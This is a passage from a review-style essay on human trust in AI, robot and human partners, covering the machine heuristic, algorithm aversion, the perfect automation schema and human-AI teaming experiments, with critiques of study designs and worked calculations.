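The average belief score was 3.79, close to the point where the two authors are equally credible, so believers and sceptics cancelled each other out and the byline seemed to have no effect. Wischnewski and Krämer also conclude from the model that participants trusted the human text more, but the coefficient they rely on applies to someone with a belief score of zero, which the scale does not allow.

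They also predicted that readers would find unwelcome arguments more credible from an unbiased machine. But the AI byline made no difference to the credibility of articles readers disagreed with, and it lowered the credibility of articles they agreed with. Belief in the machine heuristic did not explain this pattern. Perhaps readers trust a human author more for sharing their opinion but do not think of an algorithm as sharing it.

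More recent evidence is less favourable to Sundar and Kim's account. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet labelled as coming from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective, but the label had no significant effect in the full sample. Ratings differed between the labels only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

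Jung and colleagues suggest that people now notice whether a source is human or AI without consistently preferring either. If the belief also raises ratings of human journalists, the questions may partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads. However, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the label. With 233 people in two roughly equal groups, it would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation about half the time.

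### Is it a heuristic at all?

Someone who agrees that machines are accurate is expressing an opinion, which they may have formed over years of using calculators and cash machines and may apply after careful thought. Calling that opinion a heuristic adds the claim that people use it instead of looking closely at the evidence. Maria Molina, who led the research on positive and negative machine heuristics, has also called them "stereotypes", according to Penn State, and a stereotype is a belief about a category.

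Banks (2024), in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, describes what would show that people are using a heuristic. The heuristic should have more influence when something has recently brought it to mind, and it should bias later judgements. Asking people about a heuristic can itself bring it to mind, so a questionnaire may create the effect it is supposed to measure. Banks therefore follows earlier advice and uses an unrelated task to remind some participants of the heuristic, then checks whether their judgements change.

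Banks applied these tests to a different shortcut, in which people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness together. The shortcut passed in online studies, but the pattern became unstable when participants met the robot in person. Sundar and Kim's evidence does not meet this standard, because they measured how accessible the belief was but did not change it.

In Sundar's 2008 model, people can use a heuristic deliberately, as one consideration in careful reasoning, so a belief can still be a heuristic when someone thinks about it. This partly answers the objection, but it makes the concept harder to test. If the machine heuristic can be fast or slow, conscious or unconscious, then almost any effect of a belief about machines would count as an example.

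Some direct evidence suggests that people take shortcuts. *Label Effects* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that people rely heavily on source labels when judging whether to trust a text. In interviews for *When the source is a bot* (2026), about a dozen people said they had trusted answers from Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant. One said it had never occurred to them to open the sources it gave. When using Google search, participants instead scrolled through the results and chose between them. At least some participants could put the belief behind their trust into words, though, when an interviewer asked.

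Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, raises a different problem in *Minding the source*, an interview with Tammy Lin (Lee and Lin, 2025). An older theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people respond to computers much as they do to other people because they are not thinking about what they are dealing with. But heuristics should also have the most influence when people are not thinking hard. The machine heuristic would then produce the largest differences in how people respond to humans and machines under the same conditions where the older theory predicts none.

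Lee's solution is that people apply the machine heuristic only when they pay attention to the source, which happens when something doesn't meet their expectations. Lee says this model still needs testing. The booking experiment does not obviously fit it, because customers would expect an agent to ask for payment. Lee could answer that a request for a card number would make anyone consider who is asking.

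### Fact-checkers and moderators

*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment with 480 people on the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate and unbiased. Participants thought AI fact-checks were lower in quality than human ones, even though the AI fact-checks evoked the heuristic more strongly. Fact-checks by a human and an AI together also evoked the heuristic, and these improved perceived quality. Evoking the heuristic is therefore not enough to make people prefer the machine.

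Unfavourable beliefs about machines may come to mind alongside favourable ones. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, asked 291 US adults about human and AI fact-checkers that used different methods. Both the positive heuristic (algorithms are objective and precise) and the negative one (they lack human judgement) predicted trust. The negative heuristic was more likely to arise when the system weighed evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news, even though users understood the evidence-based method better. Making a system easier to understand can evidently remind people of what they think machines do badly.

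The same two beliefs affect how people see content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Molina and Sundar ran an experiment with 18 conditions that varied whether a human, an AI or both made the decision, how open the system was about its reasons, and whether it flagged the post. Penn State reports that trust depended on whether the AI moderator made users think of machines' accuracy or of their inability to judge nuance. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and experience with technology also helped predict which belief a person applied.

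Trust in a machine also depends on how much nuance a decision needs. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people spent two days using what they thought was a new social media platform. They questioned an AI moderator's decisions more than those of other moderators, but only when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment.

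These studies mostly measured opinions. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied what Reddit users did after their posts were removed, using almost 11.8 million cases from 2021 to 2025. They compared removals by bots, individual moderators and shared team accounts. Users were least likely to cut back sharply on posting after a removal by a bot, and most likely to do so after a removal by a team account. Removals by bots were also followed by the highest rate of "compliance", which the researchers defined as continuing to post without repeatedly breaking the rules.

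The two results are largely the same finding, because the researchers calculated compliance from the drop in posting and the rate of further removals, and the typical user in all three groups had no further removals. The researchers identified bots by usernames containing "bot" or "auto". Moderators were not randomly assigned to posts, so bots may have dealt with more routine violations, which people would take less personally whoever enforced the rule. The study therefore shows that people often keep posting after a bot corrects them, but not that they do so because they think machines are fair.

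### Keeping data safe and sharing a goal

A customer who gives a booking agent a card number wants the agent to use it only to pay for the ticket. One danger is that the agent has a reason to misuse it. Penn State's account of the booking experiment suggests that people trust machines here because they think machines don't gossip or plan to use their information illegally. If a customer puts the chance of misuse at *q* and the resulting loss at *L*, disclosing the number is worthwhile when the benefit of booking is greater than *q* × *L*. Believing that the agent has no motives of its own lowers *q*, even if the customer doesn't believe that the agent cares about them.

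In the drone task, participants also wanted the partner to choose as they would. Believing that the partner has no selfish motives gives them no more reason to expect this. The same view of machines could therefore make people more willing to give a machine their card number without making them more willing to let it decide for them.

An apparent lack of motives can also help a machine in bargaining. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that customers resisted a disappointing offer less when it came from an AI agent, probably because they were slower to suspect greed. The researchers call this a blind spot and suggest that making the AI more human-like could reduce it. This suggestion fits Sundar's prediction that human features weaken the machine heuristic.

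In both cases, people may be judging the agent rather than whoever runs it. Even if a booking agent has no motives of its own, the company or criminal running it may want the customer's money. Sundar has warned that phishing scams, in which criminals pose as trustworthy organisations to obtain passwords and card numbers, could exploit this trust in machines.

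## Mistakes by robot, AI and human partners: how trust falls

People who expect machines to be accurate may be more surprised than others when a machine makes a mistake. Many researchers think this surprise makes trust in machines fragile. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes some of the experiments behind this idea, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier.

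Each student saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier. The students also had an aid that judged whether a soldier was present. Some expected the aid to be a "contrast detector", a computer routine that supposedly scanned the picture for signs of a person. Others expected to see a previous participant's answers.

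Before starting, the students read that their aid was not perfect and estimated how many errors it would make in 200 pictures. On average they expected 14 errors from the computer and 46 from the person, or accuracies of 93% and 77%. Guessing would be right about half the time. These estimates measure prior expectations directly, which the drone study did not do.

### Students kept their own answers

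High expectations did not make students rely on the computer. In several experiments, the computer's answer appeared only after the student had recorded their own. At the end, students chose whether their own answers or the computer's would count for ten randomly chosen pictures, with each correct answer earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Some first learned how many errors they and the computer had made. Even when the computer had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students turned down an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

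Researchers call it *disuse* when people don't use automation that would help them, and *misuse* when they rely on it too much. A common explanation for the students' disuse is that they lost confidence in the computer after seeing its errors. The 81% figure doesn't show this, because the students might have made the same choice before the task began.

The students also gave other reasons for not relying on the aid. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted it less than themselves. When the aid and the student had made about the same number of errors, 71% pointed out that they would earn no more by switching. Others gave a moral reason that had nothing to do with accuracy, such as feeling that a reward should depend on their own work. Of the students with a human aid, 44% gave a reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with a computer.

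Students behaved differently when the computer answered first, making errors on 27% of the pictures it got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues read this as more misuse (over-reliance) than disuse (under-reliance), but any student who gave the computer's answers some weight would show such a gap, even if they used them sensibly. Students also relied no more on a computer they knew to be 90% accurate than on one that was 60% accurate, which is better evidence that they used it poorly.

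People do not always abandon a machine that fails. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each part of the plant by hand or automatically, and one part failed periodically. They rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure.

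### Overconfidence and feedback

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. Either estimate can be wrong. Suppose a student correctly believes that the computer makes 20 errors in 200 pictures. If she makes 40 but thinks she makes only 15, she will reject the computer because she overestimates her own accuracy.

Feedback on relative performance can correct both estimates. Disuse fell when students learned that the computer was doing better than they were, whether they were told after each picture, at the end or both. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results: people without experience of an aid tended to think it trustworthy,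 people who had worked with it tended to disuse it, and continuous feedback on relative performance eliminated the disuse, even when participants did not see the aid's individual answers.

Students who saw a running comparison also learned how many errors they were making themselves. That alone could have changed their minds, so the feedback result does not show that people had been judging the computer's errors too harshly.

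In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues compared algorithms with human forecasters in five experiments with over 2,000 participants. They used the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Dreslin and Baweja summarise the results in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*. The human made 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm when forecasting graduate students' performance, and 90% to 97% more when forecasting airline passenger numbers. Participants still followed the human's recommendation, even after learning that the algorithm did better.

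Dreslin and Baweja suggest several reasons. People may expect a computer always to be right, or may feel less guilty about a bad outcome if they can blame a machine. They may also forgive colleagues who show that they want to improve. Someone who blames a machine to feel less guilty may give it a low rating without expecting it to do any worse next time. But someone who thinks that machines, unlike people, don't learn from their mistakes has a reason to expect more errors from the machine.

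### What a steeper fall can show

Psychologists call the belief that automation is nearly perfect the *perfect automation schema*. If people hold it, trust in a machine should start higher than trust in a person and fall further after an error. But trust can fall further for at least three reasons, and only one involves judging the error more harshly.

The simplest is a higher starting expectation. Suppose someone expects the accuracies that the Fort Sill students did, and holds both expectations as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. In the Beta model from the first section, an expected accuracy of *m* becomes

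*m* × 10 / (10 + *k*)

after *k* errors in a row. One error lowers the machine from 93% to 85% and the person from 77% to 70%. The machine loses 8.5 points and the person 7, although the same rule applies to both. The machine also stays ahead however many errors follow, because both partners keep the same fraction of their starting values.

People could end up trusting a machine less than a human after an error if they take the error as a sign that the machine is faulty. Suppose they think that sound machines are 99% accurate, faulty ones are 60% accurate, and 15% of machines are faulty. Before seeing an error, they still expect 93% accuracy. But a sound machine errs only once in a hundred times, so a single error raises the probability that the machine is faulty from 15% to 88%.

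| Partner | Expected accuracy before | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 77% | 70% |
| Machine, judged like the person | 93% | 85% |
| Machine, either sound or faulty | 93% | 65% |

This reading of the error is harsh, but it is reasonable if machines do tend to be either working or broken, because one error is then stronger evidence about a machine than about a person.

The other possibility is that the machine's ratings fall further only because they start higher. Participants who see a partner give several wrong answers in a row may rate it near the bottom of the scale, whether it is a machine or a human. The machine's ratings would then drop more, even if participants ended up thinking equally badly of both.

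An experiment has to report where trust ends as well as how far it falls. Suppose trust in a machine falls further than trust in a person. If both end at the same level, a higher starting point for the machine or the limits of the rating scale could explain the larger fall. If trust in the machine ends lower, people are probably interpreting the machine's error differently from the person's. They might also have been less sure of the machine to begin with, since a weakly held expectation changes more with the same evidence.

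### AI, robot and human partners in two tasks

Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, measured trust before and after errors by three kinds of partner. They recruited 258 people in Japan online and assigned each an AI agent, a social robot or a human. Half the groups did two-digit addition and subtraction in their heads. The others judged whether faces in photographs expressed anger, disgust, surprise, sadness or fear.

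Participants first solved ten problems alone, then 36 with the partner. They saw the partner's answer before giving their own. The partner answered the first 12 problems correctly, the next 12 incorrectly and the last 12 correctly. Participants rated their trust in the partner from 1 to 7 before the task and after every four problems, so the first rating after an error followed four errors in a row.

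The table shows the differences between the AI and the human partner, with *r* values from the paper. The last column gives the same differences in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics.

| Measure | Direction | *r* | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (calculation) | AI higher | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Trust during the first 12 problems (both tasks) | AI higher | 0.22 | 0.54 |
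| Fall in trust after the first four errors (both tasks) | AI fell further | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The published *r* values understate the differences between groups, because the formula also counts participants from groups outside the comparison. They look modest by the usual convention, in which 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, but the initial gap in trust in the calculation task was large. The researchers report no significant difference in trust before the emotion recognition task.

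The paper describes the change in trust as "lower" for the AI than for the human. The researchers conclude that human-like features might reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, so "lower" presumably means more negative, with trust falling more steeply for the AI.

Maehigashi and colleagues report significant differences in trust levels only before the task and during the first 12 problems. Once the errors began, participants no longer trusted the AI more than the human, but they did not trust it significantly less. A higher starting point or a limited scale could produce this pattern, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that people judge an AI's errors more harshly than a human's.

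The researchers also conclude that trust in the robot was between trust in the AI and trust in the human. The robot's average ratings did fall between the other two, but the paper reports no significant difference between the robot and either of them. The results therefore support a difference between AI and human partners better than a distinct middle position for robots.

Other parts of the design also made a difference between the partners more likely. Participants believed that the AI and the robot were working with them in real time, whereas the human had supposedly answered the same problems earlier. Twelve wrong answers in a row would be strange from anyone who could do two-digit sums, and some participants may have suspected a trick. The analysis covered only 156 of the 258 people. The researchers used the first 26 in each group, after replacing those with unusually high or low accuracy.

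### Losing money in a maze

All the mistakes so far concern ability, but a partner can also lose someone's trust by breaking a promise or looking after its own interests. The US Air Force Research Laboratory studied these cases in a programme that recruited 953 participants online and 204 in person. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises the results.

Participants played the "banker" in Checkmate, an investment game. In each of five rounds, the banker lent money to a "runner" that collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn a return on the loan. The runner announced in advance how much it would pay back. The banker could watch the runner from above and see how many boxes it collected, but not how much money it made.

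The runner was supposedly either a human or Nao, a small humanoid robot, but the researchers had recorded the runner's moves in advance. The runner kept its promises in the first two rounds, let the banker down in the third and fourth, and behaved well again in the fifth. The researchers tested three ways of letting the banker down, one for each ground for trust in Mayer and colleagues' model.

| Violation | What the runner did | Why the banker lost money |
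|---|---|---|
| Ability | Ran into buildings and searched empty areas | The runner earned too little |
| Integrity | Collected about as many boxes as before | The runner kept money it had promised to return |
| Benevolence | Collected mostly red boxes | Red boxes paid only the runner |

The banker got back half the loan in each case, so any difference between the conditions should come from the reason for the loss, not its size.

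In the programme's first study, reported in *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021), the runner just returned less than it had promised. Trust fell over time by about the same amount for the human and the robot. A second study tested the three violations using only human partners, and poor ability damaged trust the most.

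The third study compared robots and humans in person. Participants' overall ratings of trustworthiness fell further for the robot than for the human after an ability or benevolence violation, but there was no difference after an integrity violation. Participants lent less money after every kind of violation, and the amounts did not depend on whether the partner was a robot or a human.

The fourth study used the same violations online and found the opposite result for ability violations, with trust in the human falling faster than trust in the robot. The effect of a benevolence violation again depended on the partner, but the effect of an integrity violation did not. The report's summary emphasises that robots lose more trust, but the online study contradicts this for ability errors, which are the kind the perfect automation schema concerns.

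The setting may explain some of the conflict. In the laboratory's published in-person work, only the robot stayed in the room with the participant, which could have made its failure more noticeable. But this doesn't explain why participants online judged the human more harshly.

#### Which ratings changed?

The laboratory's published papers on the three violations also report conflicting results. In the 44-participant study described earlier, ratings did not differ significantly between partners. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted that participants would rate the robot as more able and lend it more before anything went wrong, but neither difference appeared.

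Participants rated the human's integrity higher than the robot's after an ability violation, but lower after an integrity violation. This is weak evidence, because the result just missed statistical significance and each combination of partner and violation had only about seven people. The researchers suggest that people expect a robot to work without errors but do not think it capable of betrayal.

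Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, found differences between robot and human partners in all three ratings but none in trusting behaviour. This is better evidence that the partner label affects more than judgements of ability. The 2023 study may not be independent of the study with 44 people, whose researchers were still collecting data to increase its statistical power.

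These studies show no sign that people withdraw more money from a robot than from a human after it lets them down. The only difference found in lending favoured the robot, and it came from the small study. People may find it easier to think badly of a robot than to give up the chance of a good return from it, especially if they doubt that it wants the money for itself.

#### All-or-none thinking

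The fourth Air Force study tested the perfect automation schema more directly by measuring how strongly participants held it. One part of the scale measures all-or-none thinking, roughly the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless, which resembles the two-state machine in the calculation above. Participants who scored higher on this part lowered their ratings of the robot's benevolence more after a violation.

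This is some evidence that people judge the same behaviour more harshly in a machine, because it links the size of the fall in trust to a belief about how machines fail. But the clearest effect was on benevolence, and a belief about working perfectly should mainly affect judgements of ability. Participants may have had a general idea of a "good robot" and rated the robot lower on everything once it disappointed them.

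Alarcon argues that there was no difference after integrity violations because participants did not know why they had received less money, so they had nothing to interpret using their beliefs about machines. However, they could see that the runner had collected as many boxes as before, a strong clue that it was keeping their money. Alarcon also proposed this explanation after the results were known.

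### Do people really expect more of machines at the start?

The mechanism requires people to begin with higher expectations of machines than of humans, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Alarcon describes a supporting experiment by de Visser and colleagues, in which participants guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, a human-like avatar or a human. They initially trusted the computer most, and their trust in it fell fastest as the advice became less reliable.

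However, in a study by Yu and colleagues that Dreslin and Baweja review, 30 people used an automatic monitor to find faulty drinking glasses. Their trust began below the monitor's accuracy and gradually approached it, so they evidently did not start by assuming it was nearly perfect. The study had no human partner for comparison. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) also note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for the schema.

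*Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, on choosing job candidates and awarding bonuses. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones. Some saw a shortlist of mostly men, a possible sign of bias. The effect of this violation did not depend on whether a human, a machine or both had provided the support. In such cases, people can trust a machine less overall without losing more trust in it after a violation.

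These tasks differ a great deal, and people may well expect a computer to do near-perfect arithmetic without expecting it to make good hiring decisions. If a study does not find high initial trust in one task, that does not show that the Fort Sill students' estimates were unusual, but researchers do need to measure expectations in each new task before using them to explain a fall in trust.

### An explosion on a military mission

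The ratings in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) show how a small difference at the start can look like a harsher reaction. In the study, 44 students scouted for enemy troops in a computer-simulated military mission, following a guide who could supposedly detect explosives. The guide was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

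The guide first steered the student safely past an explosive. Later, there was an explosion a few metres ahead. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before and after the explosion. Each student completed two missions, and the table shows the average ability ratings across both.

| Guide | Ability before the explosion | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.0 | 2.35 | 1.65 |
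| Robot | 4.2 | 2.35 | 1.85 |

The robot's rating fell 0.2 points further than the other guide's, but only because it had started 0.2 points higher, and students rated both guides equally low afterwards. None of the differences between guides was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance, but a researcher who looked only at the last column could easily take the robot's larger drop as a sign that people are less forgiving of robots.

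The study could also have missed a real difference, because with 22 people per group it had a good chance of detecting only a large one. The guides were also fairly similar in human-likeness. On a five-point scale, the soldier scored 2.7 and the robot 2.2. Both were characters on a screen who gave spoken instructions and could not hear a reply.

A stronger test would give people the same expectations of both partners before the first error, for example with matched performance charts like those in *Hiding Behind Machines*. If people still lost more trust in the machine after a single identical mistake, higher initial trust or a limited rating scale could not explain the difference. Adjusting for initial ratings afterwards is less reliable because people who happen to give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower second one whatever the partner does. This drop can differ between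 groups that began at different levels.

#### When the partner did it on purpose

After the explosion on each of their two missions, students heard the guide explain what had happened. On one mission it described a failure of ability, saying that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other it said that it had made a decision about priorities and chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

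Kox and colleagues expected students to judge a robot more severely for an error and a human more severely for a choice. Earlier research had suggested that people judge machines mainly by results and humans mainly by intentions. But the explanations had much the same effect whichever guide gave them:

| Benevolence rating | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| After the explosion, before the guide explained an error | 3.1 | 3.2 |
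| After the guide explained an error | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| After the explosion, before the guide explained a choice | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| After the guide explained a choice | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Admitting an error restored ratings of benevolence almost to their level before the explosion, which was between 3.7 and 3.9. Explaining the choice improved ratings of ability, but ratings of benevolence fell further. The students apparently wanted to know whether the guide had put the mission ahead of their safety, and they blamed the robot as much as the soldier for doing so.

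## Teammates that differ in human likeness, rank and stated goals

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, tested whether features such as a human face, a military rank or a friendly greeting change people's trust in a partner they know is artificial. They had 31 adults in Australia play a simple air traffic control game in which players guided aircraft past an area under enemy fire to a landing strip. An AI teammate recommended routes by placing a green tick or arrow over an aircraft. Players could accept a recommendation with a click, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

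Players had a rank of two stars and worked with six teammates in turn. Three had a man's face and three looked like machines, and each set included a one-star, a two-star and a three-star teammate. The human-like teammates wore "AI" on their shirts to remind players what they were. All six made errors at the same rate, so accuracy gave players no reason to prefer any of them. The four missions players flew with each teammate varied in difficulty and in whether the aircraft carried passengers or supplies.

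The human-like teammates also greeted the player aloud with "I am here to help the mission succeed", while the machine-like ones stayed silent. Any preference for the human-like teammates could therefore come from the face, the voice or the assurance that they were there to help.

### Counting accepted recommendations

Gall and Stanton counted a decision as trust when the player accepted a recommendation, and as a lack of trust when the player rejected it, ignored it or took manual control. By this measure, players showed trust in 1,688 of 8,195 decisions, or 21%.

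These decisions affected the player's score, but they also reflect things other than trust. A player who can already see a safe route doesn't need to click the tick, and one watching eight aircraft may not notice it. The odds of accepting a recommendation on hard missions were less than half those on easy ones, and workload could explain this as well as distrust.

In Gall and Stanton's statistical model, players accept about 31% of recommendations from a three-star human-like teammate on an easy mission with passengers. They accept 23% if the teammate looks like a machine, and 41% if it is human-like but has only one star. The researchers conclude that people trust human-like teammates more than machine-like ones, and junior teammates more than senior ones.

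The effect of human likeness varied more than this suggests. The table below, calculated from the published coefficients for easy missions, compares teammates of the same rank. Each figure is the odds of accepting a machine-like teammate's recommendation divided by the odds of accepting a human-like one's, so a figure below 1 means the human-like teammate's recommendation was more likely to be accepted.

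| Teammate's rank | Passengers on board | Supplies on board |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Two stars | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| Three stars | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Among one-star teammates, players strongly preferred the human-like one when passengers were at risk and had no preference when only supplies were. Among two-star teammates carrying supplies, they preferred the machine. This pattern could easily be noise. People may want a more human partner when lives are at stake, but the three-star figures don't fit that explanation. The model also treats all 8,195 decisions as independent, although they came from only 31 people with their own habits, so the results are less certain than the published significance tests imply.

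The evidence on rank is weaker still. After each mission, players rated the teammate from 1 (a follower) to 7 (a leader), and the averages for all six teammates were between 3.75 and 3.95. Either the stars had little effect on how players saw the teammates, or players based their ratings on the teammates' behaviour, which didn't depend on rank. Some players did mention the stars in their comments, and one said they trusted teammates by rank at first and later "based on the situation".

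The data also contain an unexplained imbalance. Every rank appeared in the same number of missions, but the researchers recorded 3,231 decisions with three-star teammates and only 2,235 with one-star teammates. If players accepted about the same number of recommendations from each, the three-star teammates would have a lower acceptance rate because that number would be divided by more decisions.

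### Who gets the blame

After each mission, players also rated from 1 to 7 how much they blamed the teammate for errors and problems. These are the averages across all four kinds of mission:

| Teammate's rank | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| Two stars | 3.25 | 3.01 |
| Three stars | 3.55 | 3.19 |

Players blamed the three-star human-like teammate significantly more than the one-star one, much as people tend to blame a boss more than an employee. Rank made no clear difference to how much they blamed the machines. Overall, human likeness made no significant difference at any rank, but on hard missions players blamed the one-star human-like teammate 0.73 points less than the one-star machine.

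Gall and Stanton interpret lower blame for the teammate as a sign that players accepted more blame themselves. But both questions were about the teammate, and a player who doesn't blame the teammate may blame the mission's difficulty or nobody at all.

Other experiments suggest that human appearance matters less than what the teammate does. Gall and Stanton describe an earlier study with the same game in which human likeness had no significant effect on trust. *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023) varied how helpful an artificial teammate was and whether its voice sounded human or robotic. Helpfulness affected how trustworthy and intelligent people thought the teammate was, whichever voice it had. In *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) found that human-like design could increase trust, depending on how reliable the AI was, but warns that it can also make people trust an unreliable system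 too much.

### A survival expert who might be a chatbot

In some studies, participants have to work out for themselves what their partner is. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust of Perceived Human and Intelligent System Partners* (2021), Elson, Derrick and Merino asked 48 students to imagine being stranded in a desert and then on a reef. In each case, the students ranked items by importance for survival, discussed the ranking with a partner over chat, and gave a final answer. They believed they would lose course credit if they got less than 75% right.

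The researchers told every student that their partner was a human survival expert, but it was a chatbot that gave advice from a manual by real experts. At the end, 34 students thought their partner had been a chatbot and 14 thought it had been human. The table shows how each group had rated the partner after each round. Performance, process and purpose are Lee and See's three grounds for trusting automation.

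| Rating | Thought chatbot: desert | Thought chatbot: reef | Thought human: desert | Thought human: reef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.61 | 3.95 | 4.14 |
| Performance | 3.87 | 3.83 | 4.24 | 4.57 |
| Process | 4.05 | 3.95 | 4.43 | 4.60 |
| Purpose | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.26 | 4.43 |

After the desert round, the groups differed significantly only on the purpose rating, which comes closest to measuring whether the partner is on one's side. After the reef round, they differed on every rating.

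Elson and colleagues also asked students how they had decided whether their partner was human. Eleven said that the partner understood only questions in a particular form, nine that it replied too fast, and seven that it sounded scripted. Four doubted that an expert would be available, in one case at 7:30 on a Sunday evening. Students who thought the partner was human mostly mentioned how much it knew.

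These answers give good reason to doubt that believing the partner was human caused the higher trust. The researchers did not assign the belief at random, and students who were impressed by the advice may have trusted it first and then concluded that it came from a real expert. The chatbot may also have worked better for some students than for others. When it understood a student's questions, it was more useful and seemed more human, whereas a student whose questions failed because of a capital letter had reason to think it was unhelpful and a machine.

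Deception is another possible cause. The trust scale included items on whether the partner was deceptive and whether the student was suspicious of it. A student who had been promised a human expert but detected a chatbot could reasonably give it a poor score without thinking less of machines in general.

Gyory, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Is It Human or Is It Artificial Intelligence?*, came closer to separating what people believe about a partner from what the partner actually is. Student engineers worked in teams of five to design delivery drones and plan their routes. An unseen manager, human for 16 teams and AI for 15, sent them advice from a fixed list of messages, such as a suggestion to communicate more. The researchers assigned the managers at random and did not tell the teams which kind they had.

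About three-quarters of the students thought their manager was an AI. Those who thought it was human rated its messages as more helpful and the manager as more sensitive to the team's needs. The manager's actual identity made no difference to these ratings. Gyory and colleagues conclude that the ratings depended on what students believed, but here too the causation could run the other way. Students rated the manager's helpfulness before they guessed its identity, and those who had found it sensitive may have taken that as evidence that it was human.

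### The same AI under two names

To learn how believing a teammate is human or AI affects people, researchers have to control that belief. In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) paired people with an AI teammate that performed either well or badly, and told some of them that it was another human. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* describes the same result in two experiments, one on chess puzzles and the other on designing trusses, the frameworks that support roofs and bridges.

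In their ratings, however, participants judged the poorly performing teammate more competent and helpful when they believed it was human. This may be because people judge humans and machines by different standards. Someone who expects computers to be excellent at chess could call one incompetent and still think it plays better than most people. Competence ratings would then be a poor predictor of whose move people will accept.

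The label had no significant effect on how well the participant and the AI did together, whereas the AI's performance did. That is understandable, because accepting more decisions helps only if the decisions are good. If a participant is right 60% of the time alone and can't tell the teammate's good decisions from its bad ones, accepting an extra 10% of decisions adds two percentage points to the joint score when the teammate is right 80% of the time. It subtracts two points when the teammate is right 40% of the time, so the label would seem to have no effect when results are averaged over good and bad teammates.

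Not every label experiment finds such a difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of group cooperation, participants rated trust and fairness similarly whether a teammate was labelled "AI" or "human". However, they felt slightly less pressure to go along with the supposed AI, and saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

### Showing people what the agent believes

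People have no reason to expect a tool to share their goals, and some researchers think better communication would help. In *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) say that these teams often underperform, partly because their members don't understand each other well enough. If so, an AI could help by showing its human partner what it thinks the partner is trying to do.

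Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a two-player game. The participant controlled a worker walking to one of four numbered stations. An AI agent, the fetcher, had to infer which station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool there. The pair scored better if they met at the station in fewer steps.

The fetcher kept a probability for each station. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, it multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescaled all four to add up to 1. It committed itself to a station once the probability passed 0.95. Suppose all four stations begin at 25% and the worker takes a step away from three of them. The fourth station rises to

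0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.87,

which is not quite enough. A second such step takes it to 99%, and the fetcher goes for the tool. A worker can therefore help by choosing a route that rules out the other stations early, even if it is not the most obvious one.

One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by clicking a button, and a third could not see it. The analysis covered 279 people, each of whom played four scenarios three times.

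Seeing the fetcher's beliefs made no significant difference to the number of steps (*p* = 0.97), the time taken (*p* = 0.93) or the reported workload.

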